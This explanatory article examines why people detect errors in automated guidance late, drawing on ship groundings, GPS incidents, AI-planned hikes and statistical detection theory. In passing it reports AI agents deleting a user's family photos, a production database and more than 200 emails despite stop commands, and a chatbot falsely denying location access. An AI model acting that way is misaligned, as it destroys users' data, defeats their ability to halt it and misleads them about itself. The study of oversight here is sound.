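# Why humans detect AI guidance errors late and how to move detection earlier

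## From an adviser's error to the moment a person stops following it

Drivers follow route planners, ships' crews let autopilots hold the course, and office workers act on chatbots' answers or hand long jobs to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal on their own. All of these systems sometimes go wrong, and people often find out well after the first signs were visible. In 1995, for example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after more than a day on a false position. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have investigated such delays since the 1960s, and chatbots and agents have now made them an everyday problem.

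An *adviser* is a system whose guidance a person follows, such as a route planner, an autopilot, a chatbot or an agent. *Error onset* is the moment the guidance first becomes wrong. A *cue* is anything the person could observe that is more likely if the guidance is wrong than if it is right. A cue need not prove the guidance wrong. For example, a road sign that leaves out the expected town is a cue because drivers meet such signs more often on wrong roads than on right ones.

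A *visible failure* is an error that comes with an explicit signal, such as an alarm or a failed test. A *silent error* comes with no such signal, and the guidance looks the same as it does when it is right. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from automated driving, in which the car fails to sense one edge of its lane and starts following another marking on the road without ever alerting the driver.

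### An invented drive

Suppose a driver leaves home at 14:00 to catch a 16:00 ferry. At 14:20 the road forks. The port is 40 minutes away along the right-hand road, but the route planner's map gives the port's name to an inland village, so the planner directs the driver left.

| Time | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | The car takes the wrong road on the planner's instruction | Error onset |
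| 14:26 | A road sign lists three towns, and the port is not among them | First cue |
| 14:41 | The driver notices that the road is climbing into hills, and supposes it is a short cut | A mismatch, explained away |
| 14:50 | A driver who turned round now would just catch the ferry | Last safe turning point |
| 14:58 | A sign shows the port in the opposite direction, and the driver concludes that the planner is wrong | Detection |
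| 15:08 | After ten more minutes on the planner's route, hoping for a side road, the driver turns round | Disengagement |

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of the error until the person concludes that the guidance is wrong. Here it was 38 minutes, and there was no visible sign of the error for the first six. *Disengagement*, when the person stops following the guidance, came ten minutes after detection, a gap that is easy to overlook.

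The *last safe turning point* is the latest moment at which disengagement still avoids the harm. Every minute on the wrong road takes another minute to drive back, so a driver who turns round *x* minutes after the fork reaches the port 2*x* + 40 minutes after 14:20. The ferry sails 100 minutes after 14:20, so the table puts the last safe turning point at *x* = 30. This driver turned at *x* = 48 and reached the port at 16:36.

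Before leaving, the driver could have decided to compare the road number with a paper map at 14:30. That would have been a *checkpoint*, a point fixed in advance at which the person must compare the guidance with other evidence. The paper map provides an *independent check*, a comparison with a source that does not share the adviser's data or reasoning. A second phone running the same map would not have been independent and would have sent the car to the same village. Deciding also to turn round if the numbers differed would have added a *stopping rule*, a condition fixed in advance that requires disengagement once it is met. Turning round at 14:30 would have put the car at the port by 15:20.

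### Five steps, and how each can fail

Five things have to happen between an adviser's error and the moment a person stops following it: a cue becomes available, the person looks, notices a mismatch, interprets the mismatch as the adviser's error, and disengages. McBride, Rogers and Fisk, reviewing studies of people who work with automation, describe "error management" as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, divides the process more finely. It lists three preconditions for monitoring (the right information is available, the overseer can detect it, and the overseer interprets it correctly) and two for intervening (the overseer is able to act, and a workable intervention exists). The five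 steps here are close to that framework but treat looking as a separate step, because a person can miss a perfectly clear cue while attending to something else.

Sometimes there is no cue that something is wrong, or it comes too late to help. One user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop but could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 695 drawn from two public repositories of AI incidents.

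In other cases the cue exists and nobody looks. A A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte delivered to an Australian government department contained invented references, which anyone could have tried to look up. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. But checking takes effort, and people who skip it are not always being lazy. In the small study behind *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants were still unsure when to check an agent's work, even though they could take control of its screen at any time. They had to watch constantly to catch errors as they happened. One said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step needed checking.

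A person can also look and notice nothing. Bad displays and tired eyes contribute, and some cues are poor. For example, the sign at 14:26 showed three names, and the relevant cue was the absence of a fourth.

The driver then has to interpret what they have noticed. Hills are odd on the way to a port, but a short cut, roadworks or the driver's own hazy idea of the coast could explain them. The sign at 14:58 settled the question only because it left the driver with no comfortable explanation. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs, experience and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the influences on interpretation.

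Even a person who is sure the adviser is wrong may not stop following it. *Plan continuation* means keeping to an original plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another, and it can happen without the person sensing that anything is failing. *Escalation of commitment* means investing further in a chosen course after receiving evidence that it is failing, as the driver did with the ten minutes after 14:58. In other cases the person tries to stop and the system does not respond. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox, and the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she got to her computer to end the process, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. A person who does stop an adviser has to take over the work, often badly prepared for it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in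 Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* recounts that operators can be slower or less accurate after automation fails than when they do the task without it, and that this drop is more likely when the automation had been doing more of the job.

The steps help to separate two terms that are easy to confuse. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its risk of error warrants. *Automation bias* is giving automated advice more weight than other evidence. A driver using a route planner is complacent if they never read the road signs, and shows automation bias if they read the signs but believe the planner anyway. However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both, so a person may look at contrary evidence without really taking it in.

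Complacency is also hard to measure. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, researchers have often measured it as either a complete failure to detect an error or an unacceptably slow response to one. Neither alone shows that a person was complacent, because someone who checks as often as the risk warrants will still sometimes miss an error.

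### Late for the evidence, late for the harm

The driver in the example was late by two measures, 32 minutes after the first cue and eight minutes after the last safe turning point. Only the second depends on when the ferry sails. If it sails at 18:00, the last safe turning point moves to 15:50, and the same inattentive driver catches it with more than an hour to spare. If it sails at 15:10, the last safe turning point is 14:25, a minute before the first cue, so even a driver who reacted to that cue immediately would miss the ferry. Catching it would require an earlier cue or a check before the fork.

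Mole and colleagues built this distinction into an experiment. Their participants sat in a driving simulator while the automation steered round a bend. At some point in each trial the simulator added a constant error to the rate of turn, and the car began to drift towards the road edge with no alert. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Reaction time alone, the researchers argue, does not show whether a response was safe, so they measured the time left before the car would cross the edge:

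time left at takeover = time available at the failure − reaction time

One of the failures gave drivers 4.7 seconds to react. A driver who reacts to it after two seconds has 2.7 seconds left, but would have none left if the failure allowed only two. Drivers also reacted later, and their reaction times varied more, when the drift was gentle. So when an adviser's errors build up slowly, people have more time to react, but they lose some of that extra time by reacting later.

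Wang and colleagues coded incidents involving AI agents and chatbots and found both kinds of lateness. In 152 of the 695 cases, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible, but there was no meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect; 54 of those involved agents working largely on their own. One coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. In 42 cases, someone recognised the problem and tried to step in but failed. An incident can fall into several categories, and the repositories include only reported incidents, so the counts don't show how common these failures are. They do show that noticing the error sooner would not have helped in many cases.

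### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a *signal detection task*, a term from the psychology of perception. The person sees both right and wrong guidance and must decide, on uncertain evidence, when to object. Objecting to wrong guidance is a *hit*, and letting it pass is a *miss*. Objecting to right guidance is a *false alarm*. Most of the time, the guidance is right and the person doesn't object.

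How often each outcome occurs depends on two separate qualities of the observer, *sensitivity* and *response bias*. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines them for people who check AI outputs. Sensitivity is how well someone can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. A driver who learns to read the landscape gains sensitivity and gets more hits for the same number of false alarms. Simply deciding to be more suspicious shifts the driver's response bias, which increases both hits and false alarms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the same trade-off for automatic monitors of AI agents: false alarms erode users' trust and reduce what the agent can do alone, while missed detections let harmful actions through.

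Errors are harder to detect when they are rare. Suppose a route planner is wrong at one junction in 100, and an odd-looking sign follows 90% of its wrong turns but also 5% of its right ones. Over 1,000 junctions, the 10 wrong turns produce 9 odd signs and the 990 right turns produce about 50. An odd sign therefore means a real error only about 15% of the time, so it is quite reasonable for a driver to ignore one.

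If a second odd sign appears and is independent of the first, the chance of a real error rises to about 77%. *Continuing guidance*, such as a planned route, a long conversation with a chatbot or an agent's run of many steps, lets a person gather evidence as they go and withdraw at any point. But the evidence adds up only if they remember the earlier signs when the next one appears. Meanwhile, the harm from following mistaken guidance also accumulates.

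With a *single recommendation*, the person accepts or rejects the advice once, as when an air traffic controller gets one automated warning of a conflict between two aircraft. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* uses the field's usual terms for the two possible mistakes, *misuse* for accepting incorrect advice and *disuse* for rejecting correct advice. Many experiments use single recommendations because this format is easy to score. They can show how often people accept bad advice, but not how long people keep following it.

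### How older automation compares with AI advisers

Much of the evidence on late detection comes from devices such as GPS units and autopilots, because people have used them for decades and investigators have written up the accidents. These devices are not modern AI. A GPS receiver calculates a position from satellite signals, and a conventional autopilot holds a heading or an altitude by fixed control rules.

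They resemble chatbots and agents in the ways that matter most for the looking step. They are right most of the time, their output can look the same when it is wrong, and they move the person from doing the task to watching it. People are poorly suited to long passive watching whatever the machine, so findings about attention plausibly carry over.

Other findings apply less well to AI agents. As Wang and colleagues point out, the older research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators and machines with a fixed function, whereas agents take open-ended tasks, in ordinary language, from ordinary users. A navigator can learn the few ways a position goes wrong, but nobody can list all the ways an agent can go wrong, because its makers want it to handle tasks they did not foresee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes this point about testing before release. The cues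 that reveal an error also differ. Gaube and colleagues note that the signals from AI systems are often probabilistic, may drift over time, and sometimes emerge only when someone looks at many outputs together.

Unlike a driver using a GPS unit, a chatbot's user can also ask the system whether it is sure. The reply will be fluent but may be as wrong as the original guidance. Snapchat's My AI told one user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's.

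Agents also differ from older devices in that they often repair their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, marked the onset of 1,403 errors in recorded agent runs on web and desktop tasks, along with any steps at which the agent showed signs of recognising the error or recovered from it. In one run, the agent needed the departure field on an airline's site but clicked on the browser's address bar at step 3. It typed the airport code there at step 4, recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the site at step 8. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without outside help, and they ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken.

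Disengaging at the first mismatch may interrupt a repair that an agent has already begun. This risk does not arise with a GPS receiver that has a broken antenna cable, because the receiver cannot repair the cable. But the other 678 errors were still unresolved when the recordings ended, and at the moment of the mismatch the user has to guess whether the agent will correct the error.

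## What navigation incidents show about when people turn back

A broken antenna connection led the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to run aground. The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. The next evening it struck a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles west of where its officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, questioned the officers and examined an automatic log of course and speed. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), dates the error to the minute and lists much of what the crew could have noticed while it lasted.

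### Thirty-three hours on a false position

The ship's autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. At about 12:30 on the first day, the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land. The two agreed to within about a mile. This was a proper independent check, but it came too early to catch the fault that began at 12:52, when the antenna cable separated from its connector far enough to cut off the satellite signal. Reception returned for a couple of minutes at 13:09 and then failed for the rest of the voyage.

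Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, estimating the ship's position from its last known position and the distance and direction travelled, using the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. This method did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways, and an east-northeasterly wind of about 16 knots was pushing the *Royal Majesty* towards Nantucket.

The receiver did signal the change, with a one-second series of chirps like a wristwatch alarm. From then on its screen, about three inches high, showed the letters "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning). Probably nobody heard the chirps, because the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console. The letters were easier to notice, because the officers used that screen to get the ship's position. They recorded the ship's speed hourly from 15:00 on the first day to 22:00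 on the second, so they presumably read the screen about 30 times. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but they testified that they had not seen them during their watches.

The captain also required an hourly fix, a position marked by hand on the paper chart. The officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the fixes kept falling on the planned track and were not an independent check on the electronics.

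On the second evening the ship should have entered the shipping lanes to Boston, which are marked by a line of lettered buoys beginning with BA and BB.

| Time, 10 June | What happened | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | The captain asks whether the BA buoy is in sight | The chief officer says that he has not seen it yet |
| 18:45 | A radar echo appears about 7 miles away, where and when BA is due | The chief officer takes it for BA |
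| 19:20 | The echo passes 1.5 miles to port, and glare from the setting sun hides the object | The chief officer tells the captain that the ship has passed BA |
| 20:30 | A lookout reports a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts report several high red lights | The second officer, now in charge of the watch, acknowledges the reports and takes no action |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship at a position far west of the lanes | Nobody on the *Royal Majesty* acts on the call |
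| 21:45 | The captain asks whether BB has come into view | The second officer says that he has seen it, which is false |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report, and the ship sails through the water |
| 22:20 | The ship unexpectedly veers to port and then sharply to starboard | The second officer switches to manual steering |
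| 22:25 | The ship runs aground | The captain has just seen Nantucket on radar and ordered a hard turn to the right |

The echo at 18:45 probably came from the AR buoy, which marks a wreck about 15 miles from the BA buoy. The NTSB thinks it was a coincidence that the chief officer detected it just when and where he expected the BA buoy. The high red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, and ships in the lanes generally cannot see them.

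The captain had asked about the BA buoy three times by 19:30, a sensible attempt to get evidence from outside the ship. But the chief officer had identified the buoy partly from the GPS position, so the sighting he reported repeated the receiver's error. He didn't mention that he hadn't been able to see the buoy by eye, and the captain didn't ask.

The second officer noticed that the BB buoy was missing. He testified that he reported it as seen because the GPS put the ship on its planned track and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy. His false report kept the captain from interpreting the mismatch between the GPS and the radar for himself. The captain looked at the map display during his visits to the bridge that evening and found the ship within 200 metres of its track, but nobody told him about the lights.

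For most of the 33-hour delay, the officers had only open ocean to look at, so they weren't ignoring obvious evidence the whole time. The first thing outside the ship that could have exposed the error was the wrong buoy, about three and a half hours before the grounding. Before that, the only cues were on the instruments, in the letters on the GPS screen and on the Loran-C receiver, which the NTSB found no reason to think was faulty.

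The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe because by 19:20 the ship was passing a buoy some 15 miles from the one he expected, so an accurate Loran-C position would have differed from the GPS position by far more than a mile. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

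The error came to light when the ship suddenly lurched, which brought the captain running to the bridge. He switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using a single radar set to 6 miles, which left the island off the screen. The captain had someone compare the GPS with Loran-C only after the grounding, and then realised that the GPS position was at least 15 miles out.

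### Why the 200-metre alarm never sounded

The NTSB thinks the officers were relying on an alarm to warn them of bad positions. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and continuously compared it with the GPS position. If the two differed by more than 200 metres, a loud alarm sounded and a warning appeared on the bridge displays.

This comparison was useful as long as the GPS position came from satellites. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed log and the same gyrocompass:

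GPS receiver's position = last satellite position + travel by speed and heading

autopilot's estimate = last satellite position + travel by speed and heading

true position = last satellite position + travel by speed and heading + drift

The alarm compared the first two positions, which stayed practically identical however far the ship went because neither included the drift. The drift averaged about half a knot, or some 940 metres an hour, so the difference from the ship's true position would have exceeded the 200-metre limit within about 13 minutes.

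A second alarm was set to sound if the ship strayed more than 200 metres from its planned track. It also used the GPS position, which the autopilot was keeping on that track.

The comparison would also have been weak against some other slow errors. Each time the two positions agreed, the autopilot restarted its own estimate from the receiver's position. A sudden jump in the receiver's position would therefore set off the alarm, but an error that grew by a few metres at a time could carry over into the autopilot's estimate and go undetected.

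Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning and assumed that any connected device would read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a receiver identifying itself as GPS would send satellite positions or, if it had none, blanks, and did not program the autopilot to read the mark. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

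Earlier faults had taught the crew to expect obvious signs of GPS trouble. The signal had sometimes become erratic, which made the radar map jump and usually set off the 200-metre alarm, a problem the officers called "chopping". In February 1995 the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce it, and complaints fell. On the June voyage the map moved smoothly and no alarm sounded, so the officers had no sign of the only kind of GPS failure they knew. The NTSB applies a term from the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry, *primary/backup inversion*: the letters on the receiver were the primary sign of its condition and the alarm was the backup, but the crew had come to treat the alarm as the primary sign.

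The investigators' recommendations included continuous alarms and automatic comparison of independent receivers, neither of which would have required the crew to be more suspicious.

### The red light ahead of the Rosco Poplar

A similar fault nearly put another ship on a reef 27 years later. On the night of 4 May 2022, the 225-metre bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* was entering the Great Barrier Reef through Hydrographers Passage. On board was a coastal pilot, a local navigator who directs ships through difficult waters. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) later reconstructed the ship's true path from recorded radar images, and its report *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024) compares that path with the one shown on the ship's screens.

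The ship carried three GPS units, but a switch selected one at a time and sent its position to all the navigation equipment. Sometime between 02:18 and 02:35, the selected unit began to give false positions, probably because of a fault in its antenna. It still reported acceptable accuracy, so no alarm sounded. The electronic charts showed the ship on its planned track while it gradually moved off it to the east, towards Bond Reef. The ship was 1,000 metres from its displayed position by 02:52 and 1,704 metres by 03:11.

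The pilot had brought a portable unit with its own GPS for this kind of situation. But he plugged it into the ship's system without choosing the setting that would have kept its position separate, so it also displayed the ship's false position, though he believed it was independent. At 03:01 the second mate made another check, using the range and bearing of a lighthouse on Little Bugatti Reef. These came from the electronic chart, which measured them from the false position, so the result agreed with the plan.

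The pilot discovered the error from the light on Little Bugatti Reef, a *sector light* that looks white from safe water and red from dangerous water. He recalled seeing it white at 02:46. The ship had entered the red sector by about 02:56, but he didn't notice the colour until 03:11, when he ordered a turn away from the reef. About a minute later the GPS unit lost its position and several alarms sounded. When the position came back after 36 seconds, it had jumped 1.7 kilometres to the east. The ship was passing less than 200 metres from Bond Reef, where the normal distance is about 1,500 metres.

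People can stop following guidance before they have worked out the error. In the ATSB case, the pilot turned the ship because of the red light before he could say what was wrong. The ATSB's account is unclear about when he understood what had happened. One passage states that he recognised at 03:11 that the ship was east of its track, and another that nobody identified the deviation until the position jumped. After the jump, the bridge recorder captured him saying, "captain, your waypoint is off". A waypoint is a point on the programmed route, so even then he seems to have suspected the route before the GPS. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* likewise switched off the autopilot because the ship had lurched, without knowing that its displayed position was wrong.

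| | *Royal Majesty* | *Rosco Poplar* |
|---|---|---|
| Sign on the GPS equipment | A one-second chirp, then "SOL" and "DR" throughout | No alarm until the position disappeared at 03:12 |
| Checks that shared the error | Hourly fixes, map display, autopilot's estimate | Second electronic chart, portable unit, range and bearing from the chart |
| What prompted the crew to act | A lurch, then Nantucket on the radar | A red sector light |
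| Time from the fault to that point | About 33.5 hours | 36 to 53 minutes |
| Distance between true and displayed positions | About 17 nautical miles | 0.92 nautical miles |

The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver displayed a correct warning for more than a day, whereas the *Rosco Poplar*'s gave none until the pilot had already ordered the turn. This difference makes it harder to argue that the main problem on the *Royal Majesty* was a lack of information about its GPS.

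Geography accounts for much of the difference in time. The *Rosco Poplar* was among lit reefs when its GPS failed, while the *Royal Majesty* was leaving Bermuda for the open Atlantic. The gap is smaller when measured from the first external cue. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had about three and a half hours from the first radar echo of the wrong buoy, and the *Rosco Poplar*'s pilot took 15 minutes to notice that he was in a red sector.

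The red light was also a better cue than most of those off Nantucket. A navigator doesn't have to work out what a red sector means, and the colour he sees depends on the ship's actual position. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* would have had to look up the red lights on a chart, and he could explain the missing buoy as a radar failure. The pilot also had far more experience. He had taken ships through the passage 1,684 times, while the second officer had been standing watches alone on his ship for less than three weeks. The pilot saw the light himself and was giving the steering orders, whereas on the *Royal Majesty* the lookouts saw the lights and the officer who could have acted on them only acknowledged the report.

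Luck played a part too. If the reef had been a little closer to the ship's path, a pilot who noticed the light at 03:11 would have been too late. Two accidents are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

People on both ships failed to pool what they knew. From 02:39, the captain and second mate of the *Rosco Poplar* spent 20 minutes discussing, in Mandarin, why the radar and the electronic chart showed different headings. Neither mentioned the difference to the pilot, and he did not ask what they were talking about. The captain, who was new to the passage, later watched a flashing white light move until it was almost dead ahead, and assumed it was not the Bond Reef beacon.

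The vessel traffic service on shore, which tracks ships by the positions they broadcast, had also been receiving the false position. When the true position returned at 03:13, the service's software produced a grounding alert. The operator saw the ship jump sideways on the screen, took this for a software fault, and investigated for 23 minutes before contacting the ship's bridge. By then the ship was past the reef. A correct alarm can look like a malfunction when it contradicts an hour of smooth but false data.

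### What 158 road incidents can add

Ships' officers are trained, and investigators study their accidents closely. But most people who follow a navigation system are drivers, and nobody keeps an official record of the times it misdirects them. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues used news reports instead in *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), as public health researchers do for rare events with no database.

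They searched the LexisNexis news archive for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicate reports, they had 158 separate incidents. Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by severity, type and technical cause, among other things. They first classified the same 40 articles independently and agreed well enough to divide up the rest.

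The incidents killed 52 people, including two children. Crashes made up 57% of the cases, vehicles that became stranded or stuck 20%, and long detours 16%. The rest involved driving on the wrong side of the road or trespassing. In one of the detours, a group of skiers heading for the Alpine resort of La Plagne arrived in Plagne, a town 715 kilometres away.

The crashes are the least useful cases for studying when people turn back. A lorry driver whose device doesn't account for the height of a bridge may discover the error and suffer the harm in the same second. The 56 strandings and detours are closer to the invented drive to the ferry, because the driver had minutes or hours to notice the error. One British family spent four days stuck on an unsealed Australian road that heavy rain had turned to mud. They had thought their device was showing them a significant short cut. The invented driver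 explained the hills the same way, and the explanation is tempting because short cuts often do use worse roads.

The researchers identified a technical cause in 120 of the 158 incidents. In 64 of these (53%), the map had missing or incorrect *attributes*, the properties it stores about a road, such as its surface, width or clearance. A missing or misplaced road caused only five. An attribute error can leave the screen looking normal, with the car on a real road and the arrow pointing towards the destination, so the driver can see that the road is unfit for the car only by looking through the windscreen.

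The drivers were often strangers to the area, accounting for 78% of the cases where the news report made it possible to tell. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". Local knowledge probably helps a driver recognise a bad route. But the coders could not classify 37% of the incidents, so the true share could be anywhere from about half to 86%. Lin and colleagues also note that people probably use navigation more when they are away from home. If 78% of all navigation use took place on unfamiliar roads, the same share among the incidents would not indicate extra danger.

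The study provides a good deal of evidence about how people come to harm while using navigation devices. It did not record when the first cue appeared or when each driver became suspicious, so it can't be used to estimate the typical delay.

### Hikes planned with a chatbot or a map app

Reports from 2026 describe the same pattern among walkers, even though they move slowly enough to have plenty of time to reconsider. Walkers usually get guidance before they set out, so they can keep following a mistake on the mountain without receiving any further advice.

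Three hikers climbed Mount Shasta in California in late August after relying heavily on Google's chatbot Gemini for information about the route and what to pack. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), the sheriff's office said Gemini had advised them to take far less food and water than they needed. They left camp at 3 a.m. and expected to reach the summit in eight hours, by 11 a.m. The sheriff's office recommends that climbers turn back at noon if they haven't reached the summit. The hikers reached it at about 7 p.m., about 16 hours after setting out.

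Darkness exposed the problem, and an hour into the descent the hikers called the sheriff's office for directions. They then wandered off the route into a steep canyon, one of them with an injured knee, and rangers reached them in the morning. They could have told from the time, even before noon, that the plan was failing. But neither the sheriff's account nor the hikers' later admission that they had prepared badly records when they stopped trusting the plan, so the call is the first sign we can date that they knew they were in trouble. Gemini gave them bad packing advice, but their decision to carry on past noon was a separate mistake that can't clearly be attributed to the chatbot, because it is unclear whether the eight-hour estimate came from Gemini.

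Nick Meyers, who manages the climbing rangers on Mount Shasta, credited the hikers with doing some research but added, "I think they kind of turned their brains off." Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, reports this and two smaller incidents on the same mountain. One visitor pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that she was allowed to, because AI had told her so. She had seen the sign but trusted the AI more, which is automation bias. Rangers also met a man at a trailhead whose AI-generated map put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Other people were in a position to recognise the map's error at the start of the trail.

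In July, volunteers in British Columbia rescued a group of hikers who had planned their walk with Google Maps. Their printed directions for part of the Howe Sound Crest Trail gave a time of five hours and 13 minutes (Steacy, 2026, *Google Maps said a hike would take 5 hours*). The rescuers said 12 to 14 hours was realistic, because the 18-kilometre route climbs more than 1,300 metres and includes scrambling and loose rock. The printout included a warning that walking directions might not reflect real conditions.

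The rescuers made this error public when they posted photographs of the printout. The hikers must have learned at some point that they were behind schedule, but Steacy's account does not say when. In principle they could have found out early, because the printed time implies an average of about 3.5 kilometres an hour and the rescuers' estimate implies about 1.4. Terrain varies, so one slow hour would not have shown that the printed time was wrong, but two or three should have raised serious doubts. A general caveat is a much weaker cue than repeated slow hours, since it applies equally to good and bad directions.

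A headline that mentions a chatbot in a hiking incident is not always clear evidence that the chatbot made an error. A helicopter crew in British Columbia rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain, and news that the teenager had used Anthropic's Claude to help plan the trip spread across Canada and the United States. The teenager later said that they had also used Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails to plan it. Peterson does not say which of the three, if any, gave bad advice.

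### The people who turned back early

All of these accounts leave out drivers who saw a muddy track, decided the directions were wrong and turned round, because that isn't newsworthy. Suppose a navigation system sends 1,000 drivers up the same bad road, 980 turn back within ten minutes, and 20 get stuck. If reporters write only about the 20, every driver in the news persisted, although only 2% of all the drivers did. These numbers are invented. The real share who persist could be higher or lower, and we can't work it out from news stories.

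Lin and colleagues acknowledge that news coverage may also favour fatal incidents, which would inflate the share of deaths in their collection. The count of 52 deaths still shows that serious harm happens, but not how often.

Accident investigators do a little better, because they also study some near misses. The *Rosco Poplar* is on record because its captain and the traffic service reported that it had almost run aground. But if the pilot had noticed the red light at 02:57 and corrected the course, there might have been no near miss to report.

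Rescue figures are another reason for caution. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, according to the park's superintendent. If following AI advice regularly led to rescues, their number might have jumped, but Peterson found no such jump. Mount Shasta was heading for an average year, with about a dozen rescues, and Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October, compared with 466 in the whole of 2025. These totals are too coarse to rule out a small effect, but they are consistent with most people who get poor advice noticing in time or coming to no harm.

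Watching ordinary journeys is a better way to find people who turn back early. Lin and colleagues compare their findings with those of Brown and Laurier, who studied video recordings of 15 everyday drives with GPS. The drivers had plenty of trouble, including wrong destinations, unwanted routes, out-of-date maps and badly timed instructions, but they and their passengers worked out what to do with the instructions as they went along. Brown and Laurier object to the idea of a docile driver who obeys the device blindly.

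The errors in the two studies also differ. Inaccurate positions and the devices' failure to adapt when drivers left the route on purpose caused major difficulties in the everyday recordings, but neither appeared in any of the 158 news reports. One possible reason is that drivers quickly notice when the arrow on the screen is on the wrong street, but don't notice that the database has the wrong surface for a road until the car sinks into it. Another is that a wrong arrow seldom leads anywhere dangerous, even if the driver is slow to notice it.

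The recordings show that people don't always follow navigation devices blindly, but fifteen journeys are a small sample, and people may drive more carefully with a camera in the car. None of the drivers faced anything like the Australian mud, so we can't tell from the recordings how they would behave after two hours on a deserted road.

### Cues that look clearer afterwards

The other difficulty is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know what it was. The timeline of the *Royal Majesty*'s last evening encourages this bias because it lists the events that turned out to matter, one warning after another. Between those warnings, the second officer mostly saw something the timeline leaves out, a detailed map showing the ship exactly where it should be, from equipment that had proved highly reliable for more than three years.

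The NTSB tried to make some allowance for this. It concluded that the second officer had reasonably ignored the fishing boat's radio call, which named a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was. The English part of the call conveyed no urgency, and the fishermen spoke Portuguese when they told each other that the ship was in the wrong place. Anyone reading the transcript today knows that the call was about the *Royal Majesty*, but the second officer had good reason to think it was about another ship.

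A fairer test is whether anyone had identified the cue as a warning before the accident, and several cues pass. A company circular from 1992 listed not sighting a navigation mark by the expected time as a reason to call the captain, so not sighting the BB buoy should have led to a call even if the map looked perfect. The officers already knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant. Red had meant danger on the Little Bugatti Reef light long before the *Rosco Poplar* arrived. Mount Shasta's noon turnaround was also an established recommendation, although it is unclear from the news reports whether the three hikers had heard of it.

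The radar echo at 18:45, by contrast, gave the chief officer no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. It appeared at the right time, in the right direction and at the right distance, and it matched the buoy's plotted position on the screen. Good practice still required him to identify the buoy by eye, and he should have told the captain that he had not.

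## How early an error could be found with the evidence available

To call a detection late, we need some idea of how soon anyone could have made it. Statisticians compare people with an *ideal observer*, an imaginary person who sees the same cues, knows how strongly each one indicates an error and forgets none of them. The ideal observer has only the evidence that has arrived so far, so it is also slow to detect an error when that evidence is weak.

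### Adding up the evidence

*Sequential detection* means taking in evidence one piece at a time and deciding after each piece whether to stop or carry on. The standard procedure comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The observer starts with the *prior odds* that the guidance is wrong, before seeing any cue. At each check they work out a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of what they saw if the guidance is wrong, divided by its probability if the guidance is right. They multiply the odds by this ratio. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

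log odds now = log prior odds + sum of the log-likelihood ratios so far

The observer stops when the total reaches a threshold. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average, according to *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky's (2024) survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work.

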